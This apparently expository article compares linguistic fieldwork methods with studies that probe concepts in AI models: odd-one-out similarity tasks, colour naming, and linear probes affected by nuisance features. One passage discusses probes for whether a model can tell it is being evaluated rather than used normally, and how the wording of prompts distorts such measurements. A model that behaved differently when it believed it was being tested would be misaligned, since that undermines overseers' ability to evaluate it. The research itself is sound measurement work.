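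The languages differed in how finely they divided the clips. Speakers of Yélî Dnye used only three verbs for all of them, and speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, used more than 50. The boundaries between categories also differed. English speakers use "break" both for snapping a thread by hand and for smashing a pot. Sranan, a creole language of the Caribbean, has the verbs "koti" and "broko", which come from English "cut" and "break", but a linguist who relied on those origins would misjudge how the verbs are used. Sranan speakers use "koti" for the thread, because it separates cleanly, and "broko" for the pot.

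Moore and colleagues warn against treating the map as a description of what the verbs mean. It combines 28 languages, and perhaps none of them has a verb whose meaning includes predictability. The kind of object and the kind of tool might explain the pattern equally well. Majid and colleagues checked how well the combined map fitted the individual languages, and found average correlations of 0.83, 0.79 and 0.62 for its three main dimensions. The map summarizes most of the languages well, but it can hide what is unusual about one of them. For example, one of the three Yélî Dnye verbs covers both tearing cloth and some ways of cutting carrots. Levinson says it means severing something along the grain.

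### Does the domain exist for the speakers?

Lucy objected more generally that a researcher who shows people colour chips has already assumed that colour is a category for them, a problem that better statistics cannot fix. In his view, words may look like a coherent set only "because the analyst so groups them". He argued that linguists should first find out whether the words behave alike in the grammar of the language. Colour words are adjectives in English, verbs in Samoan and particles in Chinook. Even in English they do not all behave alike, since we can "blacken" or "whiten" something but not "yellowen" it. Some linguists have proposed that colour verbs include an idea of change or becoming. If so, colour chips would not reveal it, because they never change colour.

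Majid accepts that grammar is one kind of evidence but says there are others. In Arrernte, an Australian language, colour words belong to a larger set of words for the surfaces of things, including how they reflect light, rather than to a grammatical class of their own. The linguist David Wilkins gave Arrernte speakers a word and asked for the first word that came to mind. They nearly always answered colour words with other colour words, and rarely answered other kinds of words with colour words. This is good evidence that Arrernte speakers treat colours as a group. The result doesn't extend to other languages, but linguists could test Lucy's objection in each of them the same way.

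A kit can also miss part of a word's meaning even when the domain is real. In some languages, basic colour words also convey texture or succulence. Majid notes that these words cover much the same ranges of hue and lightness as ordinary colour words, so the results from the chips are still informative. But the chips do not vary in succulence, so a researcher could not learn about that part of the meaning from them. Moore and colleagues describe the responses to a kit as projections of a word's meaning onto the grid, and recommend checking them against texts and everyday speech. Majid warns that researchers who rely only on a kit may overlook the emic perspective entirely.

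Some languages have no general word for "colour" or "body", and Anna Wierzbicka, a linguist who has long criticized this kind of research, doubts that their speakers have the concept. She grants that people can have a concept without a word for it, but asks how anyone could prove that they do. Majid responds by having people sort pictures or videos without naming them. Researchers have since adapted this kind of task for language models.

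Sorting and naming do not always give the same groups. Choi and Hattrup (2012), in *Relative Contribution of Perception/Cognition and Language on Spatial Categorization*, showed 223 English speakers and 225 Korean speakers a video of one object being put in or on another, then asked which of two other videos was more similar to it. In many of the comparisons, both groups relied on the same features. They differed more when one video matched in containment and the other in tightness, and each group then tended to follow the distinction its own language makes. So the words people use are good evidence about their language's categories, but people can notice similarities that their usual words don't mark.

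Wierzbicka also objects that "the most important things are invisible". A video can show a physical act, but many words depend on values, intentions or relationships. Majid replies with a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed American students a short film of moving triangles and a circle. Most of the students described a love triangle and gave the shapes personalities, such as heroic or villainous. The experiment shows that people readily see intentions in very simple pictures, but not that a researcher can control which intentions they see. A kit needs that control to vary one invisible attribute while keeping the rest the same.

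Olga Lovick and Siri Tuttle's study of two severely endangered Alaskan languages, also in Lahaussois and Vuillermet's collection, came closer to this. They wanted to know how speakers tell someone not to do something. Some of their video clips showed people breaking traditional social norms, and others showed people doing things that were merely foolish or slightly dangerous. They asked speakers to advise the people in the clips as if talking to their own grandchildren. Speakers generally preferred indirect advice, especially when someone had broken a norm, so a difference that was not visible in the clips affected what they said. But Lovick and Tuttle already suspected that these norms mattered, so they knew which difference to film.

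## What happens when models are given similar sorting and naming tasks?

Majid's sorting tasks, in which people group pictures without naming them, closely resemble the odd-one-out task that researchers now use with AI models. In this task, a person or model gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The researcher does not say what kind of likeness counts, so the person or model has to choose the criterion. Each pair of objects appears with many different third objects, and researchers measure the pair's similarity by the share of those trials in which neither object is picked as the odd one out.

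Researchers can also ask for similarity ratings, as Marjieh and colleagues did with numbers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from musical pitch. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, generally rated two tones as less similar the further apart they were, but its ratings rose again for tones an octave apart, as people's do. However, raters differ in how they use a numerical scale, and asking for choices instead of ratings avoids that problem.

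### From choices to dimensions

Suppose the objects are a cherry, a banana, a fire engine and a yellow taxi, which make four possible sets of three. In each set, the model keeps the two fruits or the two vehicles together. A program then looks for weights that would reproduce these choices, giving each object a weight of zero or more on one or more dimensions. It calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the products. The most similar pair in each set should be the pair the model kept together.

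One dimension is not enough here. The fruits stay together when a vehicle joins them only if both fruits have higher weights than the vehicles. But then a cherry shown with two vehicles would be more similar to either vehicle than the vehicles are to each other. With two dimensions, the program can reproduce all four choices:

| Object | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 2 | 0 |
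| Banana | 2 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 |
| Yellow taxi | 0 | 2 |

The similarity of the two fruits is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, and the similarity of a fruit and a vehicle is 0. If s(i,j) is the similarity of objects i and j, the probability that they stay together when the third object is k is

exp(s(i,j)) / [exp(s(i,j)) + exp(s(i,k)) + exp(s(j,k))].

For the cherry, the banana and the fire engine, the fruits stay together with a probability of about 96%.

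The program never received the words "fruit" or "vehicle". If the model had judged the objects by colour, it would have kept the cherry with the fire engine and the banana with the taxi, and the program would have found dimensions that a researcher might call "red" and "yellow". But with only these four objects, a researcher cannot tell whether the first dimension in the table is "fruit", "food" or "small". To find out, they would have to add other objects, such as a loaf of bread and a marble.

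With real data, the program starts with random weights on many dimensions, often 100 or more, and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It also penalises large weights, which shrinks most of them to nearly zero, and drops dimensions that no longer matter. The result summarises the choices but may not fit them perfectly. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances in a space must obey, such as the rule that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.

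### Sixty-six dimensions

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. The objects came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. These form over a billion possible triplets, so each model judged a sample of 4.7 million that more than 12,000 people had judged in an earlier study. The people and Gemini saw photographs, while GPT-3.5 read the objects' names and definitions.

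Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 the earlier study found for people, and further dimensions added little. The dimensions predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new triplets and 63.4% of Gemini's, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The models did not always answer the same question the same way, so even a perfect description could have predicted only about 65% of GPT-3.5's choices and 74% of Gemini's. As a control, the researchers gave each object a list of random numbers, generated choices from those numbers and ran the same program. The resulting dimensions made no sense, which is good evidence that the program does not produce meaningful dimensions from any data it is given.

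The researchers named the dimensions after finding them. Ten of them looked at the 12 objects with the highest weights on each dimension and described what the objects had in common in one or two words. The lead authors then chose a label. For GPT-3.5, the researchers looked at photographs of objects that the model had encountered only in text. Many labels seem safe, such as "headwear-related", but others are less certain. When the researchers asked a later Gemini model to name the same dimensions from pictures, it called one "obsolete technology" where they had written "round/curvature-related", and another "different watercrafts" where they had written "grand/spectacular". They treat such cases as the model failing to generalize, but a few top-scoring pictures may fit either name. They also acknowledge that each dimension combines several attributes.

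Each model had 66 dimensions, of which 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. GPT-3.5 made some finer divisions than people did, separating fruit from vegetables and wild animals from livestock. The human data included dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had. GPT-3.5 may have lacked them because it was given definitions instead of photographs. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 detailed descriptions of the photographs instead of definitions, a colour dimension appeared. Gemini had seen the photographs, so its lack of these dimensions is better evidence that it differs from people.

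Du and colleagues call a correlation above 0.4 strong. But at 0.4, one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, so two dimensions could count as a match and still differ on many objects.

### An "animal" dimension that included cages

In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared people with VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 cannot answer questions, so for each set of three photographs, they treated the two with the most similar activations in the second-to-last layer as the pair it chose. From 20 million such choices, they obtained 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

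Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round", or semantic, such as "food-related", without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or a mixture of the two. Four other image networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions.

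The researchers then checked the names of VGG-16's dimensions in three ways. They mapped which parts of a photograph contributed most to a dimension, generated new images that scored as high as possible on it, and altered single properties, for example by turning a white toilet black. The results largely agreed with the names. But the names fit less well when the researchers looked for photographs that scored high on one of the network's dimensions and low on its closest human counterpart, or the reverse. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some photographs of animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Its "string" dimension also included things that were not like string.

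The earlier checks had mostly used images for which the name worked. Similarly, a linguist who asked only about the cassette and the cup would have no reason to doubt that "kkita" means "in". The cages show that "animal" is the wrong name, but not what the dimension represents. It might be a texture that fur and wire mesh share, or it might reflect how often people photograph animals behind bars. Mahner and colleagues also found that people and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions, so agreement on the odd one out is weak evidence of a shared category.

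### Naming colours

Models that accept images can also do the naming task that fieldworkers use. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed Berlin and Kay's 330 colour chips to six small models (the abstract counts five) and allowed one word per chip. On 111 highly typical colours, the models gave the same name as people 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set, they agreed with formulas that predict human colour names only 64% to 83% of the time. The formulas may account for part of the drop, but the drop also fits linguists' finding that, for spatial words, very clear examples can hide differences in where categories end.

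In the main experiment, the researchers showed the models 957 plain squares, each a different colour, and asked each model to name every colour 100 times. The models could choose any name in simple, everyday language. They shared 21 terms, including "green", "teal" and "maroon", which made up about 68% of the answers, but differed in how much they added to these. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" and "dark blue". However, Qwen2.5 was less consistent. It used only two of its names for the same colour all 100 times, while GLM4.1V did so with 24.

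The researchers also translated the question into nine other languages. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese and 13 in Spanish, but only six each in French, Japanese and Korean. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the differences to the amount of training data in each language. But a term counts as shared only if every model uses it, so one model with poor French can shorten the French list. The list omits "vert" ("green"), although green was the colour the models mentioned most often in French. The number of shared terms is therefore a poor measure of how finely the models divide colours.

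Two further experiments show how much the names depend on things other than colour. When the same 957 colours appeared on objects such as mugs and sofas, Qwen2.5 used the 21 shared terms in about 90% of its answers, up from 55%. InternVL3 added words like "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers for sofas and 6% for cubes. Among versions of InternVL3 with the same image-processing part but language models of different sizes, the share of common terms was 73% in the smallest, 60% in a middle-sized one and 79% in the largest. The names may therefore reflect how the language part chooses words more than which colours the model can tell apart. People's colour names also depend on the object, which is a reason to vary the objects in a kit for testing people or models.

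### Scoring models by their likeness to people

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 language models with people on 2,539 sets of three words. For each set, at least 17 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The researchers calculated each model's choices from its activations. At the layer where each model agreed best with people, instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following instructions, matched the majority on 77% to 82% of the sets, compared with 82% for the average person.

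The disagreements are more informative about the models' own groupings. Most people matched "cat" with "meow", but all the models without instruction tuning matched it with "rat". People matched "dryer" with "lint", while these models chose "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association, while models more often match them by type, though they warn that they have only a few examples. The overall score cannot show this difference because it counts every disagreement as an error. For each model, the researchers used a layer chosen for its agreement with people, and other layers may arrange the words differently.

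Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about 128 of the THINGS objects. Each question asked which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers mapped each model's answers in 30 dimensions, then rotated and resized the map to fit a map of human judgements as closely as possible. Instruction tuning was the best predictor of a good fit, even after they took the models' size and design into account.

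The extra training may help by changing how a model groups objects, or only by making the model better at answering the question. Linhardt and colleagues' results suggest that the explanation depends on the model. Instruction tuning raised the agreement between Qwen-2.5-7B's activations and human choices from 66% to 79%, so something changed inside that model. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose only from 81% to 82%.

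More capable models also don't always fit the human map better. Some of the open models fitted it better than GPT-5.4, although they scored much lower on a standard reasoning test. FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did well. A poor fit is hard to interpret when looking for model-native concepts, because a model that answered at random would fit poorly, and so might a model that divided the 128 objects consistently in a way that no person would.

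### Do the groupings survive a change of task or prompt?

People can judge the same objects by different criteria, so a model's groupings might depend more on the question than on any lasting organization. Studdiford and colleagues examined this in another study, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025). They used 46 round objects, 25 made by people and 21 fruits and vegetables. Both groups had a similar range of sizes, so size and kind varied independently, as in a good etic grid.

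The researchers asked three models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Some questions specified size or kind, and others gave no criterion. Without a criterion, the models' maps correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 with a map of people's judgements of kind, and at 0.50 to 0.57 with a map of their judgements of size. So the models tended to group objects by kind, but size also influenced their choices.

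The correlation with the corresponding human map was 0.76 to 0.82 when the question was about kind, but only 0.34 to 0.63 when it was about size. Qwen-2.5-14b matched people's size judgements less well when asked about size than when the question didn't specify a criterion. The groupings therefore change with the instruction, but not always in the way they do for people.

Du and colleagues thought that the wording of their prompts had a negligible effect on their overall conclusions. In one of their examples, however, GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they told it to focus on "red" or "color". One example does not show how often this would happen over 4.7 million triplets, but it suggests that the lack of a "red" dimension reflects what the model attends to by default rather than an inability to use colour.

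The results also depend on whether researchers use a model's answers or its activations. Du and colleagues compared similarities based on a model's answers with similarities calculated from its activations. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which accepts images. Linhardt and colleagues found the largest gaps between the two methods in small models. Llama-3.2-1B's activations matched people's choices on 80% of the word sets, but its answers to prompts matched on only 48%, about the rate expected from guessing between two words. They also found that the order of the two words made a large difference only in the smaller Qwen models.

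There is also evidence that models relate objects to one another in stable ways. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama3-70B some descriptions paired with the words they defined, followed by a new description, and asked for the word. They used the model's activations for each of the THINGS objects to calculate how similar the objects were to one another, and repeated this with different numbers of examples in the prompt. The similarities after one example correlated at 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. Models that did well on the task also arranged the objects in ways that resembled one another.

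Xu and colleagues call this structure "context-independent", but they changed only the examples, and the task was always to find a word for a description. Their results are therefore compatible with those for the round objects, where the question itself changed. A model may have a stable arrangement of concepts for one task and use only parts of it for another. To show that a grouping comes from the model rather than the task, researchers would need to find it in several tasks, including some that do not mention similarity.

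### How well do stimulus kits transfer?

In some ways, kits work better with models than with people. A model can judge millions of triplets, a task that would bore a person. Researchers can also calculate choices directly from activations, which lets them test networks that have no words. And because the odd-one-out task doesn't specify how to compare the items, it can reveal distinctions that nobody asked about, such as livestock versus wild animals.

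The choice of objects still limits what researchers can find. THINGS contains concrete objects that people can recognize and name, so the object studies could miss categories that apply mainly to code, punctuation or document layout. They could also miss the influence of spelling, because they do not vary it in a controlled way as Marjieh and colleagues' study of numbers does. A kit for models could vary properties that affect a model, such as how a word divides into tokens or how often it occurs in text.

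With language models, the stimuli are often words too, so each object has already been sorted under a human label. Photographs avoid this, although someone still has to choose the objects. Researchers' names for dimensions are less of a problem, because anyone can check the weights and propose a better name. But dimensions that are hard to name tend to get little attention. Du and colleagues rated six of GPT-3.5's dimensions and nine of Gemini's as hard to interpret. In Mahner and colleagues' study, uninterpretable dimensions accounted for about 8% of the variation that VGG-16's dimensions explained, compared with 4% for people. Some of these dimensions may be noise, but they are an obvious place to look for concepts that people do not share.

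Researchers can also compare models with each other instead of using people as the standard. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) divides the dimensions of 162 image models into those more universal across the models and those more specific to one. This division doesn't depend on human names for the dimensions, although the study then tests how well both groups predict human choices. Researchers could study the model-specific dimensions for their own sake, for example by checking whether they predict a model's mistakes.

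Even a dimension that predicts a model's choices very well might not correspond to anything the model uses, because a separate program fitted the dimension's weights to those choices. Du and colleagues removed the "protective" dimension from the table of weights for GPT-3.5, and the predicted choice in one triplet stayed the same. Removing the dimension changed only their description of the model, and they could not change GPT-3.5's activations. With an open model, researchers could change the activations and check whether the model's choices change as the dimension predicts.

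Stimulus kits therefore help find possible categories and show that a proposed name is wrong, but they cannot establish by themselves that a model uses a category. Most of these studies also stop after one round. A linguist who found a word that seemed to cover both animals and cages would go back with pictures of empty cages, fences, fishing nets, and animals in open fields. The same pictures would help show what VGG-16's "animal" dimension responds to.

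## Does a probe find the model's category or the researcher's label?

A stimulus kit can suggest that a language or a model draws a certain distinction. Linguists usually test this with a controlled contrast, a comparison of two items that differ in only one respect. For sounds, the items are a minimal pair, two words that differ in only one sound. Morris Swadesh based his 1934 definition of the phoneme on such pairs, and under it the native speaker decides whether a difference counts. *English Sounds in Context* (2020) quotes the definition as the "smallest potential unit of difference between similar words" that a native speaker can recognize as different.

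### Minimal pairs for sounds and meanings

Aspiration, the puff of breath that can follow a consonant such as k or t, distinguishes words in some languages but not in others. In English, "kit" is still "kit" if the speaker adds a puff of breath after the t, but it becomes "kid" if the speaker replaces the t with a d. *Describing Sounds*, a chapter in the open textbook *Psychology of Language*, uses this example to show that t and d are separate phonemes in English but plain and aspirated t are not. In Hindi, plain and aspirated t are separate phonemes.

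Hmong, a language of Southeast Asia and southern China, has the same contrast for k. According to course notes from Brigham Young University, "khov" ("sturdy") and "kov" ("to touch") differ only in aspiration, and English has no such pair. An English-speaking linguist could easily write both words the same way and conclude that they were a single word with two unrelated meanings.

One pair is enough to show that a difference matters. Failing to find a pair shows less, because the linguist may not have collected the right words. The linguist can then check where each sound occurs. English speakers aspirate the k sound at the start of "can" but not after the s in "scan", so aspiration alone could not distinguish two words in either position.

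Linguists reason about meaning in the same way, by asking speakers whether a sentence suits a situation. Matthewson's *Semantic fieldwork* describes two versions of this test, with examples from Gitksan, a language of British Columbia. In one version, the linguist keeps the situation fixed and changes the form of the sentence. Gitksan speakers imagined a friend who was hosting a potluck and hoped someone would bring fry bread. The linguists then asked about two ways of saying "I'll bring it", one with the plain future "dim" and one with the progressive "yukw dim". Only the plain future worked as an offer.

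In the other version, the linguist keeps the sentence and changes the situation. Gitksan speakers use "gat" to mark that they know something from someone else's report. To test whether the event had to come before the report, researchers tried the sentence "Florence went riding yesterday" in two situations. In one, Florence had announced the ride in advance, and in the other she had mentioned it afterwards. The sentence was acceptable in both, which is evidence that the order doesn't affect the use of "gat".

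A contrast can also correct a gloss. Bohnemeyer (2011), in *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation*, discusses a Yucatec Maya verb made up of "extinguish" and "blow". The verb means something like blowing at a thing in order to extinguish it. "Blow out" seems an obvious translation, but it doesn't fit, since speakers saw no contradiction in saying that someone "extinguish-blew" a candle and it did not go out.

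A speaker may reject a sentence because the grammar is wrong or because the linguist mispronounced it, so Berthelin, in *Semantic elicitation*, recommends asking what makes the sentence strange. When speakers explain the difference between two sentences, Berthelin treats the explanation as a clue about what to test next, since people rarely know the exact rules they follow. Bohnemeyer counts an answer as data only once the linguist knows how the speaker understood the task and what they meant by it.

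### How researchers train and score a linear probe

A probe also depends on a contrast between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They defined each concept and had a language model write pairs of short texts on the same template, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year," and Sarah posts, "I need the followers to see this." A language model then labelled the texts again, and the researchers kept only the pairs with opposite labels. This left 11,854 texts for ambition.

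The researchers ran each text through a model such as Llama-3-8B and recorded its activations at every layer. They trained separate probes for each layer, using either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, so that the probe's output moves towards 1 for texts labelled ambitious and towards 0 for the others.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the texts, used 10% to check it during development and kept 20% for the final test. They took a probe output above 0.5 to mean that the concept was present. At every layer after the initial one, the probe's accuracy (the share of test texts it classified correctly) was well above the 50% expected from guessing.

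Many studies report a different score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the probe gives a higher output for a randomly chosen text with the concept than for a randomly chosen text without it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The test texts normally come from the same source as the training texts, so if another property correlates with the label in training, it usually will in the test too, and a probe that uses it will still score well. Jake's and Sarah's messages, for example, differ in ambition but also in whether they mention a large number. If large numbers are more common in the ambitious texts, a probe could be detecting them instead of ambition.

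### Two perfect scores that measure different things

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) calls such a property a nuisance, an attribute that differs from the target concept but may occur with it in the data. Suppose the target T is a restaurant review's verdict on the service, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, and the nuisance N is its verdict on the food, coded the same way. The table compares a score that equals T with one that equals T + 0.5N.

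| Review | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the mixed score, every review that praises the service gets at least 1, and every other review gets at most 0.5. Both scores therefore rank all the reviews correctly, which gives them an AUROC of 1, and with a cutoff of 0.75 both have an accuracy of 100%. But changing only a review's food comments from bad to good raises the mixed score by 0.5 and leaves the other score unchanged. The same happens with any weight on N between 0 and 1, although the size of the rise depends on the weight.

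A score that depends mainly on food can have a high AUROC for service if good service and good food usually go together. Suppose that 90% of the reviews with good service also have good food, and 90% of those with bad service have bad food. If we pick one review with good service and one with bad service at random, the score T + 1.5N (where T is service and N is food) puts them in the wrong order only when the first has bad food and the second has good food. The chance of this is 10% × 10%, or 1%, so the AUROC is 0.99.

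### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein tested whether real probes behave like this in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four combinations of target and nuisance. One was service and food. In another, Klein trained probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', with the person's gender as the nuisance. The other two used Amazon reviews, with a negative opinion as the target. The nuisance was negation (words such as "not" and "never") in one, and whether the writers referred to themselves (with words such as "I" and "my") in the other.

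Klein varied how often the target and the nuisance agreed in the training texts, from 50% (no correlation) to 90%. For each combination, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes, using several methods and seven layers of the model.

Klein tested the probe with a kind of minimal pair, two versions of a text that differed in the nuisance and, as far as possible, in nothing else, and measured how far the probe's score moved between them. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset. A language model made the others, for example by swapping "he" for "she" in a biography or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" in a product review. Klein used an edit only if two language models both judged that it had changed nothing else that mattered. They approved 93% of the edits to biographies but only 41% of those to restaurant reviews.

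Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These show how much a score changes when the wording changes but the target and the nuisance stay the same.

The table shows only probes that were trained on texts in which target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time and were statistically equivalent in AUROC to the best one. A sensitivity of 0 means that the edits caused no average shift in the expected direction, and 1 means that they moved the score as far as the average gap between the two target classes.

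| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Changing only what a review said about the food could move a "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. The placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. The gap is large, although the comparison is not quite fair for the restaurant reviews, because the placebo edits were smaller than the edits to those reviews.

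A probe's AUROC was a poor guide to its sensitivity. Among the more accurate probes, the two were positively correlated in some settings and negatively correlated in others. Checking that a probe responded to its target was also a poor guide. When an edit changed the service in a review, the score of every near-best service probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, but these probes' sensitivity to food ranged from slightly below zero to 0.89.

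In the tests on Amazon reviews, the probes learned the first-person association from the training sample. When Klein made both nuisances agree with the target 90% of the time in training, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If the probes had picked up natural associations, they should have been more sensitive to negation, because in ordinary reviews negation is more common in negative opinions (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while the first person is about equally common in both.

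When Klein removed the correlation from the training texts, the average shift mostly disappeared for the biographies and the Amazon reviews. It fell less for the restaurant reviews, where Qwen probes still had sensitivities of up to 0.28. Individual scores still shifted when the food changed, although many of these shifts cancelled out in the average. One likely reason is that, in the model's activations, the directions for good service and good food are similar, so a probe that responds to one also partly responds to the other.

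Researchers who have labels for the nuisance can reduce the problem without writing any edits. Klein removed the average nuisance difference from the activations before training some additional probes, then chose the probe that did best on texts where target and nuisance disagreed. For the service probes on Qwen, this reduced the sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.34 with almost no loss of AUROC. But a probe can do well on these texts without measuring service, because a score that simply reversed the food rating would also rank them perfectly.

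Two other language models checked a sample of the approved edits to negation and marked 12% to 22% of them as having changed the opinion or a fact, or broken the text. Klein had human labels only for the restaurant reviews, where 94% of the approved edits were correct. These errors make the exact figures uncertain, but the ranking of the probes was similar when Klein included the rejected edits.

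### The same concept in different prompts

Klein's probes started from labelled texts. Researchers can also create a contrast by putting different instructions before the same text, as some do when they look for a model's awareness of being tested. They tell the model in one set of prompts that it is being evaluated and in another that it is in ordinary use. They then subtract the average activation for the second set from the average for the first to get a direction, which they score by how well it separates other test questions from real user requests.

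The method does not specify how to word the instructions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, paired them in all 36 combinations, and placed them before the same tasks. Noël then calculated the correlation between a model's score and its size across four sizes of Qwen2.5.

The wording of the prompts could reverse the relationship between model size and score. With an evaluation prompt that said human supervisors were watching, the correlation between size and score was +0.94 when the other prompt described an agent partway through a user's job, and −0.82 when it described a private everyday chat. Over all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both of their results lie within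 this range of correlations.

Four models are very few for a correlation. But the relationship between size and score for a given wording was similar when Noël used different halves of the test items, so it was not just noise. Two other model families, with six and four sizes, also gave both positive and negative correlations.

The directions also differed. Noël compared them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different wordings had a cosine of about 0.37. Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings. The common part might reflect something about being tested, or another difference that all the prompts shared.

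A linguist who asks everyone the same leading question can get very consistent answers, and asking more people will not reveal the problem. Noël similarly found that adding test items made comparisons between models only slightly more reliable, while adding wordings helped much more. Even under favourable assumptions, reliable comparisons would need about nine wordings, and researchers typically use one. These results concern the measurement, and Noël does not claim that models are unaware of being tested.

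### Control tasks and later checks

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised another doubt about probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can do well by memorizing words. For example, a probe for parts of speech could learn that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb even if the model doesn't represent nouns and verbs as groups.

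Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem with a control task. They gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might always be labeled 7, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe's accuracy shows how much it can memorize. Researchers can then report selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites their finding that probes can score highly on random control tasks.

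Later researchers used smaller probes or measured how much information a probe needs to learn the labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues still use versions of these checks. They retrained their probes with random labels and with activations from random text, and compressed the activations so that a probe had fewer than 80 weights instead of 4,096. The smallest probes still detected the concepts well, so they probably did not succeed by memorizing.

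However, a control task doesn't detect when a probe relies on a nuisance feature. Suppose a service probe relies mainly on comments about the food. Random labels have nothing to do with service or food, so the probe will do badly on them and appear selective. The control task shows that the probe found real information in the activations, but not whether that information is about service or food.

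Noël adapted the idea to directions that come from subtraction instead of training. In a reanalysis of one earlier study, Noël randomly reversed some of the subtractions so that the resulting directions had nothing to do with evaluation. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompts could also tell the test questions from the user requests, with an AUROC of 0.993.

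Other researchers have studied whether the model uses what a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a separate problem from reading it accurately. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction for a property, removed that direction from the activations and measured the change in the model's performance. Unlike a control task, this tests whether the model uses the direction. But if the direction mixes service with food, removing it affects both, and a drop in performance will not show which one mattered. The test therefore works best after researchers have checked the direction for nuisances.

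### What a controlled contrast can settle

A controlled contrast is most useful for testing a specific alternative explanation. Devbunova, for example, used test requests in a different format and showed that a probe for evaluation was mostly detecting format. In Klein's results, adding or removing negation words changed the scores of the most accurate opinion probes very little, so those probes were probably not mainly detecting negation words.

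*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examines a similar alternative explanation, that probes trained on one grammatical pattern might do well on new sentences only because those resemble the training sentences. The study compared the probes' accuracy across 40 sets of sentences with the sets' similarity in length, words and activations. It found that similarity affected the probes' accuracy but did not account for their success.

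A test can rule out only the alternatives that researchers have thought of. Klein examined one nuisance at a time and did not address others, such as review length. New data can show that something is wrong without showing what it is. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that predicted how well people wrote in a foreign language lost accuracy on texts from new collections. The study suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognize the language and the topic. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary language, topic and proficiency separately.

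Linguists have the same difficulty when they don't know what to vary. Mayan languages have hundreds of word roots for how things are positioned or arranged, and European languages mostly lack words for these distinctions. Linguists can't begin with minimal pairs because, as Bohnemeyer says, "we don't know the dimensions of contrast". Bohnemeyer instead collects typical objects for each root, then asks speakers to arrange an object, such as a rope, in each of the ways the roots describe. These demonstrations suggest which differences to test. Researchers studying models hope that methods that don't start with labels will also suggest what to test.

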